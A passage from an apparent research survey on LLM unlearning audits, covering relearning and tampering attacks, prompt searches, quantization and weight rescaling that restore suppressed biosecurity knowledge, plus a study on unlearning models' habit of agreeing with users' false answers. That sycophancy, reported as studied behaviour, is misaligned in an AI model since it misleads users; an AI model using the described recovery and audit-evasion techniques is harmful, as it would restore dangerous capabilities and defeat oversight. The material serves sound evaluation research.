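In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a habit instead of a body of knowledge, and they increased the attacker's budget in stages. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, often agreed with a user's wrong answer when instructed to please the user, even on questions they otherwise answered correctly. Tang and Khanna trained each model to answer with this instruction as it would without it. They also made a hardened version by simulating a relearning attack during unlearning.

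They then trained the models on examples of the old behaviour, with one training step per example. The table shows how often the models repeated a user's false claim on new questions. The original QwQ did so 71% of the time, and the original R1 did so 63% of the time.

| Model | Before the attack | 10 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, unlearned | 1% | 65% | 86% | 73% |
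| QwQ, hardened | 3% | 4% | 86% | – |
| R1, unlearned | 5% | 83% | 56% | – |
| R1, hardened | 8% | 11% | 24% | 67% |

An auditor who used ten examples would have passed both hardened models. With 25, the hardened QwQ did no better than the ordinary unlearned one, so even the ranking of the two methods depended on the number of examples. The hardened R1 withstood more examples but had failed by 50. Tripling the learning rate had a similar effect to adding examples. Ten examples were then enough to bring the false claims back to 73% for QwQ and 50% for R1.

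The results also depended on which parameters the attack trained. Tang and Khanna stored the unlearning in an adapter, and the attack in the table continued to train that adapter. When they instead merged the adapter into QwQ's main weights and attacked by training a new one, the ordinary unlearned model repeated false claims only 2–3% of the time after ten examples, but 88% of the time after 25.

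For comparison, the researchers trained the original models on the same ten examples and tested them on questions where they had previously resisted the pressure. QwQ now gave in on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%, well below the 65% and 83% for the unlearned models. This suggests that the unlearned models had kept much of the habit of giving in. But the original models may have been especially sure of their answers to these questions, and they already had the habit on others, so they are a poor substitute for a model that never had it.

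### Slowing a model without removing anything

Critics of relearning tests object that a developer can make a model slow to train without removing anything from it. A very small model shows how. Suppose its output is $sw$, where $s$ is fixed, and an attacker trains $w$ from 0 until the output is close to 1. With squared error and learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining gap by

$$1 - \eta s^2.$$

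With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the gap falls below 5% after 29 steps if $s = 1$ and after 2,995 steps if $s = 0.1$. The two models give the same output at the start and contain equally little knowledge, so knowledge does not explain the difference in recovery time. An attacker can reduce the 2,995 steps to 29 by raising the learning rate a hundredfold.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues slow relearning in real models with a method called SpecDef. It greatly increases how strongly a few layers stretch certain inputs, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay practically the same, and its benchmark scores moved by no more than one percentage point, but ordinary training steps become far too large in some directions. When the researchers applied a strong version to an unlearned Llama model, every relearning attempt at all five learning rates wrecked the model, even though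 SpecDef hadn't removed any biology knowledge.

The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the change can undo it by splitting each affected layer into several milder ones. Replacing each layer with $k$ layers reduces the largest stretch from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$, so four layers reduce a stretch of 10,000 to 10. The model grows in proportion to $k$, so the attack takes more compute but remains feasible. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

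A slow recovery is hard to interpret without a baseline. Rosati and colleagues edited a small language model to forget a classification task, and the model then took about 252 steps to relearn the task. A version never trained on the task took only 75. Lost knowledge can't explain the extra steps, because the second version never had that knowledge, so the edit must have made learning harder in some other way. *UNO* (2025) found that whether an unlearned model relearns faster or slower than the baseline can depend on the data. After 50 updates, its unlearned image generators had recovered less than a retrained model on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces.

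The problem gets worse if developers make slow relearning their goal, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that 60 relearning samples raised an NPO model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 63%, but only to 36% with an added defence against retraining. This is a large improvement against that attack, but it is weak evidence that the defence removed more biology knowledge, because the defence could have just made the model harder to retrain.

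Supporters can reply that an obstacle is still useful. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse, which slower training can help prevent, from attacks by motivated people with the skill to get around it. A developer mainly worried about accidental misuse could certify how hard the capability is to recover, without claiming that it was removed.

Auditors can also include known ways of undoing these obstacles in the attack family. The measured recovery time for SpecDef would then be much shorter, and the extra resources the larger model needs would count towards the budget. This only works for obstacles that auditors know about. If a developer invented a new one, the measured recovery time would be too long until someone worked out how to reverse it.

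Auditors can best answer the baseline objection by running the same attacks on a reference model, with the same search for good settings, and publishing both recovery times. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, it has probably kept something useful. If it recovers much more slowly, the auditor should look for an obstacle or damage. Training a reference model is expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can make this comparison at 6.9 billion parameters without paying for the original training.

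## Does passing one kind of test predict passing another?

If results carry over between adversary classes, an auditor could save a lot of work by running only the strongest kind of attack and treating a pass as covering the rest. Otherwise, someone has to test each class separately, and the certificate has to list the classes it covers.

Passing a weak test doesn't guarantee passing a strong one. One of the student models that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained matched the reference model's outputs but still relearned Korean quickly. Using a strong test in place of weaker ones is more promising. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to designing a building to withstand several times the expected load. They suggest testing models with tampering attacks, which alter the activations or weights, even when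 real attackers will only be able to prompt them.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

To test this, Che and colleagues used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints per method during unlearning and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

Five of their eleven attacks added text to the prompt. In three of these, a program searched for the text, in the fourth another language model wrote it, and in the fifth a person did. The same text had to work for every question, so it couldn't steer the model towards a different letter each time, as the prompts of Rybak and colleagues might have.

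The other six attacks were tampering attacks. Two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important, and three fine-tuned the model. One fine-tuning attack used Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers and trained either an adapter or all the weights. Some settings used papers from the forget set and others used harmless ones, so the results mix relearning adversaries with fine-tuning adversaries.

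The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions for the best version of each method, judged by how much biology it suppressed and how much general ability it kept. Circuit breaking, RMU, GradDiff and TAR appeared earlier. RMU+LAT trains RMU to withstand perturbed activations, RepNoise pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise, ELM trains the model to answer like a novice, and PB&J removes selected directions from the activations. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 for long written answers.

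| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
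| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The best of five prompt attacks raised the circuit-breaking model's score by two points, while tampering raised it by forty. An auditor who used only prompts would have thought circuit breaking worked almost perfectly. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points, far more than one step could have taught. Che and colleagues say that 16 steps were enough to undo the best unlearning methods, although their list of settings includes attacks of up to 50 steps.

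TAR, which is designed to resist fine-tuning, was the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning settings raised its score by more than ten points. But the TAR model could barely write, so Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* similarly reports that models recovered little after relearning because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

Poor fluency can't fully explain the result, because GradDiff damaged its model's writing just as badly and that model recovered to 67%. TAR's training may have given some real protection against short attacks. That protection probably wouldn't have lasted, given how quickly Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained a TAR model at higher learning rates.

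### Predicting other attacks and outdoing them

Che and colleagues put the gain from each attack on each model into a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that together reproduce most of a table. If $g_{ij}$ is the gain from attack $j$ on model $i$, and $\bar g_j$ is that attack's average gain, three patterns give the approximation

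$$g_{ij} \approx \bar g_j + \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_{ik}\, v_{kj},$$

where $s_{ik}$ is how strongly model $i$ shows pattern $k$ and $v_{kj}$ is how much attack $j$ depends on it. These three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Eleven unrelated attacks with equally variable gains would have given only about 27%, so the attacks must have a lot in common.

The eleven attacks aren't interchangeable, even though three patterns account for 89% of the total variation in their gains. The most important pattern separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology from the other nine attacks. The method also gives more weight to attacks whose gains vary a lot, and fine-tuning usually produced much larger gains than prompts did. The three patterns could therefore miss much of what makes one model easier to prompt than another.

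The five input attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one usually resisted the others. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly and variably, both with each other and with the input attacks. Among the tampering attacks, disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia best predicted how well a model resisted input attacks.

Fine-tuning on biology was a worse predictor but a stronger attack. The better of its two versions matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues therefore describe it as a conservative estimate of what prompts could achieve. They checked this with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the authors linked to the institute could see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

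They also tried to predict the best input attack's success on models from an unlearning method they had not used to fit the predictor. Using the results of four other attacks, their predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering attacks. That is a useful improvement, but an auditor would still need to run several attacks to get it. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of input attacks' average success.

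### What these results can support

The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are snapshots from the same eight training runs and all started as the same model. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and use their significance levels only as a rough guide. They repeated the study with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests and found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, though nine is too few to rule one out.

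The results also carried over poorly to another test of the same subject. WMDP scores had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the UK institute's own evaluation of biology that could be misused. After accounting for that correlation, most tampering results on WMDP did little to predict how a model would do on the institute's evaluation. An auditor who attacks a model on one benchmark therefore learns something about other attacks on that benchmark, but much less about other questions.

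A more serious problem for certificates is that almost none of these models passed fine-tuning. An auditor wants to know whether a model that survives fine-tuning will also survive prompts, and only models that survive fine-tuning can provide evidence about that. The only candidates here were TAR models, which could hardly write. The 64 out of 65 result shows that fine-tuning is a good way to catch bad models, but not that a model that passes is likely to survive prompts.

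Passing one kind of test may also stop predicting success on another once developers train their models to pass the first. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models hardened against fine-tuning often complied with harmful requests under simpler attacks that involved no training.

### Rankings that change with the attack

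The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the attack used to test them, so a developer who runs only one attack may not learn which method works best. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this when they compared twelve methods on WMDP in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They had the models relearn the forget set for 100 steps and, separately, fine-tuned them for 250 steps on unrelated tasks. The table shows biosecurity accuracy for two of the methods on Qwen2.5-14B.

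| Attack | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on comparing sentences | 70% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on judging film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Relearning the forget set | 69% | 79% |

After the three unrelated tasks, RMU looks close to real removal, while NPO has clearly failed. RMU scores higher after relearning, though. Without a reference model, it's hard to say how much of the 79% is new learning, but an auditor who used only unrelated data would have had no warning of that score.

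The two studies differ on which attack best predicts whether prompt attacks will succeed. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia predicted this better than fine-tuning on biology. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to prompts was more closely associated with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the same benchmark, but their unrelated data, numbers of steps and unlearning methods differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement. An easier test whose value depends on such details isn't a safe replacement for the attack it is supposed to predict.

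Rybak and colleagues compared NPO with SimNPO on WMDP. The two models had nearly the same accuracy before any attack and recovered similarly when retrained, but the prompt search succeeded on 60% of the questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, the search succeeded more often against SimNPO. An auditor could not have predicted from the models' accuracy before the attack, or from their recovery when retrained, which one this search would break more often.

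*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compares eight measurements of activations with the success of four attacks on 26 or 27 unlearned models. Only one attack, which puts examples in the prompt, had correlations that were both statistically significant and stable when any one model was left out. The researchers therefore make no general claim about ranking models across attacks.

### The worst case over attacks, formats and precision

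If no single test can stand in for the others, a certificate could require a model to pass all of them. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, by Drew Proud and Nick Fram of the AI company Reflection, writes this requirement as

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}_f(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))) \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ is the edited weights, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of attacks within a budget $B$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of question formats. The function "cast" rounds the attacked weights to the numerical precision users will run, and $\mathcal{M}_f$ is the model's score in format $f$. The highest score over all combinations of attack and format must stay below a threshold $\tau$. The edit must also do only limited damage to the abilities the model is supposed to keep.

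Proud and Fram tested existing unlearning methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. No method met the whole requirement.

Proud and Fram trained some models to refuse questions about film directors, and trained others to keep refusing even when someone removed the direction in their activations linked to refusal. Under that attack, the hardened models still refused at least 89% of the time, while the ordinary ones never refused. But eight steps of fine-tuning reduced refusals to 20% or less in all six models. Proud and Fram didn't test fewer than eight steps, so the hardened models might have kept refusing slightly longer than the ordinary ones. Still, training models to resist one attack gave them little protection against a different one.

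Perl skill was measured by how many programming problems the model could solve. In all five runs, applying RMU to one layer roughly halved that number without too much damage to Python, Bash or ordinary text. After training on only eight examples, each of the five models regained at least half of what it had lost, so they had evidently kept much of the skill.

Editing more layers was harder to control. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of problems solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, so it was hard to stop at the right point. In other such runs, the model often lost too much of its Bash ability before it had lost enough of its Perl ability. Proud and Fram point out that a model that no longer writes working Perl hasn't necessarily lost what it knew about the language.

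The researchers list several other limits. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and writing short programs is much simpler than making a weapon. Some results come from exploratory runs, or from problems they had also used to choose the edit. Attacks that failed to recover something might have succeeded with a larger budget or another question format.

### How the question is asked

The model that picked Ottawa from a list was one of two that Proud and Fram had trained to refuse geography questions. Both models refused all 159 test questions. When the list of candidates included the right answer, they chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model, so they had kept nearly all the facts.

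The test was good evidence that the edited models had kept the facts, but an attacker would have gained little from it, because a much smaller model could answer the questions about as well. That model had proposed the candidate answers, and its list included the right one for about 92% of the facts. Over all 159 questions, its own majority answers were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the edited models.

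The deeply edited models that still identified every fact through yes/no questions had been changed with RMU. Their accuracy at ranking possible completions had fallen to between 47% and 60%. All 24 versions of this edit also exceeded the study's limit on damage to other abilities.

Question format can affect test results even for models that haven't undergone unlearning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) turned WMDP's multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open questions most of the time. It almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and in that format it was about as accurate on the questions it had often refused as on the others.

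The researchers found that the instruction to answer with a letter caused the difference. With an open question, signs of a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. With a multiple-choice question, the model selected a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never developed. When they switched off ten parts of the network that favoured the answer letters, the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The increase was small, but switching off random parts of the same layers had almost no effect.

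Multiple-choice questions are better than open ones at revealing knowledge behind a refusal. But they can miss the kind of damage that Reisizadeh and colleagues found in an NPO model. Fan and colleagues found that the NPO and RMU versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy (28% and 27%). When the models had to write their own answers, the RMU model gave the correct information 16% of the time and the NPO model 2%, compared with 70% for the original. The NPO model often produced malformed text. On Qwen2.5-14B, NPO also reduced the score on school mathematics to zero, while RMU kept it at 90%. An auditor should therefore use both formats and check that the model can still answer harmless questions in each.

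### Rounding the weights

Developers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with 16-bit ones. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a weight keeps only two or three significant digits. A small change $\Delta w$ that moves a weight $w_0$ away from zero disappears if

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}.$$

For a weight of 0.0123, the limit is about 0.00003, or a quarter of one percent of the weight.

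Gentle unlearning can consist largely of changes this small. In some of Proud and Fram's early Perl experiments, the drop in the probability of correct programs was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit models than in the same models during training. A developer who ran the tests before saving the model could have certified more forgetting than the released version had.

Rounding can erase an attack in the same way. When Proud and Fram retrained an edited model on eight Perl examples at a very low learning rate, 82% of the recovery disappeared in the 16-bit version, though the uncertainty was large. At ten times the learning rate, nearly all of the recovery remained. In both experiments, the precision of the calculations changed along with that of the stored weights, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole effect.

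Their criterion tests attacked models at the precision users will run. This is the right way to check the developer's edit, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them and run the result at any precision. For open models, taking the maximum over the attacker's choice of precision as well would be safer.

Rounding a model's weights more coarsely can restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, at full precision, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after rounding to 4 bits. This doesn't always happen. In tests by Fan and colleagues, 4-bit rounding raised an NPO model's score for knowledge of forgotten Harry Potter material from 2 to 30, but barely changed the accuracy of NPO and RMU models on WMDP.

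Auditors also can't predict the effect by counting how many weights changed. In another experiment by Proud and Fram, rounding erased about 40% of the weight changes from fine-tuning that removed refusals, yet the models complied with harmful requests about as often as before. The only reliable check is to test the version that people will use.

### Why more access doesn't always make a stronger attack

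Rounding is a garbling of the weights, so a rounded model can't contain more information about a fact than the full-precision one. It may still answer more questions correctly, because rounding can remove part of the obstacle that kept the model from answering, much as fine-tuning on harmless text does. This is consistent with the ordering of access, which compares the best possible tests at each level, because asking a direct question is usually far from the best test of a set of weights.

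For the same reason, an attack that uses more access can do worse than one that uses less. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compares a search that uses the weights to find effective prompts with two methods that only prompt the model. The search usually did better. On one Llama model, it raised biosecurity accuracy from 27% to 62%, while the other methods left it at about 25%. But on a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM, accuracy reached 49% with the search and 54% with a conversation over several turns.

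Someone who has the weights can also hold that conversation. The risk from this adversary is therefore at least 54%, whatever the search achieved. If $s(a)$ is the score after attack $a$, and every attack available to a customer is also available to someone with the weights, then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{customer}}} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{weights}}} s(a).$$

Someone with a model's weights can also use input attacks, so a model that resists every attack available to them resists every input attack too. But a model can resist the few tampering attacks an auditor tries and still fail against an input attack. On the original Llama model, Che and colleagues' best input attack scored 75% and their best tampering attack scored 71%, so someone with the weights can score at least 75%. An auditor testing a model against a powerful adversary should include the attacks available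 to weaker adversaries and report the highest score.

Finding a prompt that recovers the capability may require access to the weights, but once someone publishes it, every customer can use it. Anyone who certifies a model against customers alone therefore has to specify whether the certificate covers prompts found by people with more access.

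## Does removing information make relearning slow?

When an unlearned model relearns quickly, researchers usually conclude that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. Chen and colleagues draw this conclusion from several studies in which a little extra training revived forgotten material. Many people also assume that a model will relearn slowly if the knowledge is truly absent. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of their training data because they expected a model that had never learned the dangerous parts to be much harder to misuse. If both inferences were sound, auditors could use recovery time to measure removal, and developers could make a model tamper-resistant by removing information from it.

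Rosati and colleagues argue that the information in a released model doesn't determine how long relearning takes. They support this with proofs about tiny models and experiments on larger ones. The proofs are convincing, but one of the experiments doesn't support the strongest conclusion they draw from it.

### A model that knows nothing and learns in one step

In the smallest example, the input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct label is $X$ itself. The model outputs $aX$, where $a$ is its only weight. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the label.

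An attacker then trains the model on labelled examples. The squared error is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

because $X^2$ is always 1. The slope of this error is $a - 1$, which equals $-1$ at release. Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the slope, so with a learning rate of 1 the new weight is

$$a_1 = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1.$$

The model now outputs $X$ and makes no errors.

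The input already contained the answer, so the model only had to learn to pass it on, without recovering anything hidden inside itself. Similarly, a language model that has read a lot of ordinary biology but no virology might know none of the removed facts and still learn them quickly, because it already understands most of the background a virology textbook requires.

The example also applies to data filtering. Suppose the model has a second weight for some useful task, and the developer trains only that weight, using harmless data. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data, but the model can still learn the harmful task in one training step. A certificate based only on the weights containing zero information about the harmful data therefore can't guarantee that relearning takes more than one step.

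Adding another weight gives the opposite result. Let the model output $abX$, so that the error is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. The slope is $(ab-1)b$ for $a$ and $(ab-1)a$ for $b$. Consider two releases, both of which always output 0:

- At $(a,b) = (0,1)$, the slopes are $-1$ and $0$. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to $(1,1)$, and the error is zero.
- At $(a,b) = (0,0)$, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes either weight.

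The outputs contain equally little information, but recovery takes one step in one case and infinitely many in the other. An attacker could also easily avoid the infinite recovery time by changing both weights to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output would then come within 1% of the correct value in eight steps.

Rosati and colleagues built a larger version on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model, attached a classifier for news topics, and set one of the classifier's matrices to zero so that the classifier's internal representation was the same for every article. They also multiplied the signal entering that matrix by a scale $s$, then trained only the zeroed matrix, with a fixed learning rate. The median run recovered after one update at $s = 1$, 31 updates at $s = 0.0625$, and 306 at $s = 0.02$. At $s = 0.015$, no run recovered within 500 updates. Dividing the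 learning rate by $s^2$ removes these differences.

This clearly shows that recovery time can vary while the information in a representation stays at zero. It is weaker evidence about removal, because the researchers had already trained the rest of the classifier on news topics and left it in place. That training may explain much of the fast recovery at $s = 1$.

### A model that keeps everything and relearns slowly

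A model can also keep all the information about a fact and still take as long to relearn it as a model that never saw it. Suppose a model consists of one number, $\theta$, which starts at 0 and is the model's prediction. The training data contain one harmful example, whose label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and many harmless examples with the label 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, training on an example moves $\theta$ halfway towards that example's label.

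If the harmful example comes last, $\theta$ ends at $0.5Y$. If ten harmless examples follow it, $\theta$ shrinks to about $0.0005Y$. In either case, anyone who reads the weight exactly can get $Y$ from its sign, so both models contain the full label.

Now an attacker trains on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 until the prediction is within 0.1 of the label.

| Model | Weight at release | Information about the label | Steps to relearn |
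|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example last | $0.5Y$ | 1 bit | 16 |
| Ten harmless examples afterwards | $0.0005Y$ | 1 bit | 22 |
| Never saw the harmful example | 0 | 0 bits | 22 |

A relearning test can't distinguish the second model from the third, even though one contains the whole label and the other none of it. Coarse rounding could erase a trace this small, but a tester who reads the exact weight would find it immediately.

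Rosati and colleagues tested the effect of training order on Pythia-160M by placing a fixed amount of training on one task at different points in a longer run. The model tended to relearn the task faster when the original training came later. Recovery time for news classification fell sharply when that training was near the end of the run, while a text-generation task showed a smaller dip. The researchers didn't measure the information in these models, so the experiment shows only that order affects recovery time.

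*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* provides evidence from a model whose internal knowledge is easier to check. As fine-tuning continued, the deleted rules became less and less probable, and they began to take longer to relearn while probes could still read them almost perfectly. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than a network with random weights took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression. The model relearned rules at the three higher levels much faster than a new network learned them, as long as its representations of them survived. These results come from a single run.

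*DETER* also reports a model that learns more slowly than one that was simply never trained on the data. Both models were trained with medical documents filtered out, but for the slower one, *DETER* also applied gradient ascent to some of the removed documents once every 50 steps. It then measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model trained with both methods needed 2.09 million. The attacker could choose the best learning rate for each model, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the twentyfold difference.

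Gradient ascent may have erased medical knowledge that the filtered model had picked up from the remaining documents. Or it may just have made medicine harder to learn, or left the model with worse predictions to recover from. *DETER* leaves open whether the two models differ in how much they know or in how they organise it. Even the larger figure is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

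*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* likewise separates a model's starting point from how hard it is to train. For a simple kind of loss, the paper's upper bound on relearning delay depends on the model's current error on the forget set and on how unevenly that error curves in different directions, neither of which measures how much information the model has kept.

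### The same function at a different speed

Some changes to a model's weights leave its behaviour exactly the same. Language models use attention to determine how much each earlier token matters for the current one. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and it scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights, for example, leaves every score and every output unchanged.

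Many models also rotate their queries and keys to encode word order. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that rescaling works with these models too, because multiplying a query by a number before or after rotating it gives the same result.

But rescaling does change how the model learns. Suppose a model has one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$, and we train its output $qk$ towards 2 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the *other* weight, so shrinking one weight makes the other move less.

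| Starting weights $(q, k)$ | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2.05, 0.7) | 1.435 |
| (4, 0.25) | 1 | (4.025, 0.65) | 2.616 |

All three models start with the same output. The second makes about twice as much progress as the first, while the third overshoots the target. Rescaling can therefore make training faster or less stable, depending on the model and the learning rate.

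In general, suppose someone multiplies the query weights by $\alpha$ and divides the key weights by $\alpha$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the result is exactly the same as training the original model with separate learning rates:

$$\eta_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{key}} = \alpha^2 \eta.$$

With $\alpha = 8$, the query weights learn 64 times more slowly and the key weights 64 times faster. An attacker could get the same effect by setting the two learning rates directly instead of rescaling the weights.

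This limits any certificate that relies on information alone. Rescaling doesn't change the information in the model, so the certificate must promise the same number of steps $B$ for every rescaled version. That promise is only true if it holds for the fastest version:

$$B \le \inf_{\alpha > 0} \tau(\theta_\alpha; A).$$

Here $\theta_\alpha$ is the rescaled model and $\tau$ is its recovery time under attack $A$. Releasing a version that recovers slowly doesn't help, because an attacker can rescale the weights in a single pass, without data or training. The certificate could still be useful if even the fastest version recovered slowly, but removing all the information doesn't ensure this, as the model that outputs $aX$ shows.

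Developers can also make changes like this quickly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that SpecDef, their method for slowing training, takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

Many modern optimisers adjust the size of their updates automatically, but *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that the standard ones don't avoid the problem when both versions of the model use the same learning rate. Adam, a very common optimiser, largely cancels the difference in slopes and gives both versions updates of the same size, which are too small for the enlarged weights and too large for the shrunken ones.

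Kim also rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 124 million parameters. The rescaling barely changed the model's loss at first, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of an unscaled copy. Periodically rescaling each pair to make its two matrices equal in overall size removed nearly all the difference.

Auditors could borrow this idea and balance every model before attacking it, so that their results don't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. This would make comparisons fairer, but it wouldn't guarantee a minimum recovery time, because the balanced version isn't necessarily the one that relearns fastest.

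### The re-test of the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues applied query–key rescaling to two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, one trained on unfiltered data and one on the most strictly filtered data. They set aside 100 of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and trained all the weights on the rest for 293 updates of four questions each. They ran each version three times, changing only the order of the questions.

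| Model | Scale $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one and finished about ten points behind it on the training questions. Rescaling the filtered model closed that gap. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed anything from it.

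From this, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Later in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, and the data support only that narrower claim.

The biggest problem is that the paper doesn't compare the two models at their fastest settings, which its own argument requires. It tries to speed up the filtered model, but runs the unfiltered one only at its original scale and at a scale that slowed it down. If a scale of 8 helped the unfiltered model as much as it helped the filtered one, most of the gap between them would come back.

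They also used only plain stochastic gradient descent at one learning rate. Since rescaling is equivalent to changing the learning rates of the query and key weights, an ordinary search over learning rates might have helped either model. Kim's results suggest that the effect of a given scale would differ under Adam, but they don't show whether the gap between these two models would remain.

The near-perfect match is on the training questions and partly reflects memorisation. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, that gap could be chance or a real difference, and repeating the training in a different order doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on so few questions.

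The re-test also used a very different attack, with 1,172 quiz questions instead of the original 305 million tokens of biology papers. Quiz questions can teach a model how to guess, and the re-test's question pool included the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as too easy to guess. Some of what the models learned may therefore have been about quiz questions and not biology.

The slowed version of the unfiltered model raises another doubt, because training seems to have damaged its knowledge instead of just adding to it slowly. O'Brien and colleagues measured the model's accuracy at 52.8% on all the questions before any attack, but after the rescaled training it got only 42.7% of the held-out questions right. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

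The re-test shows that the recovery gap in one attack can depend heavily on how a developer happened to scale the weights, but filtering may still provide some resistance. A fair test would attack both models at many weight scales, with several learning rates and optimisers, and compare the best attack on each.

### The scrubbed news classifier

BERT-Tiny, a language model with only two layers, took about 252 steps to relearn a forgotten task. Rosati and colleagues trained it to sort news articles into four topics, then tried to make it forget how to tell world news from business news while still recognising sport and technology. They pushed its internal representations of world and business articles towards those of randomly chosen sport and technology articles. They counted a model as recovered once its accuracy on the forgotten topics reached 75% and its predictions were reasonably confident.

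| Model | Accuracy on forgotten topics | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Before scrubbing | 91.7% | 0 |
| Scrubbed, average of three runs | 53.4% | 252 |
| Never trained on the news task | about 50% | 75 |
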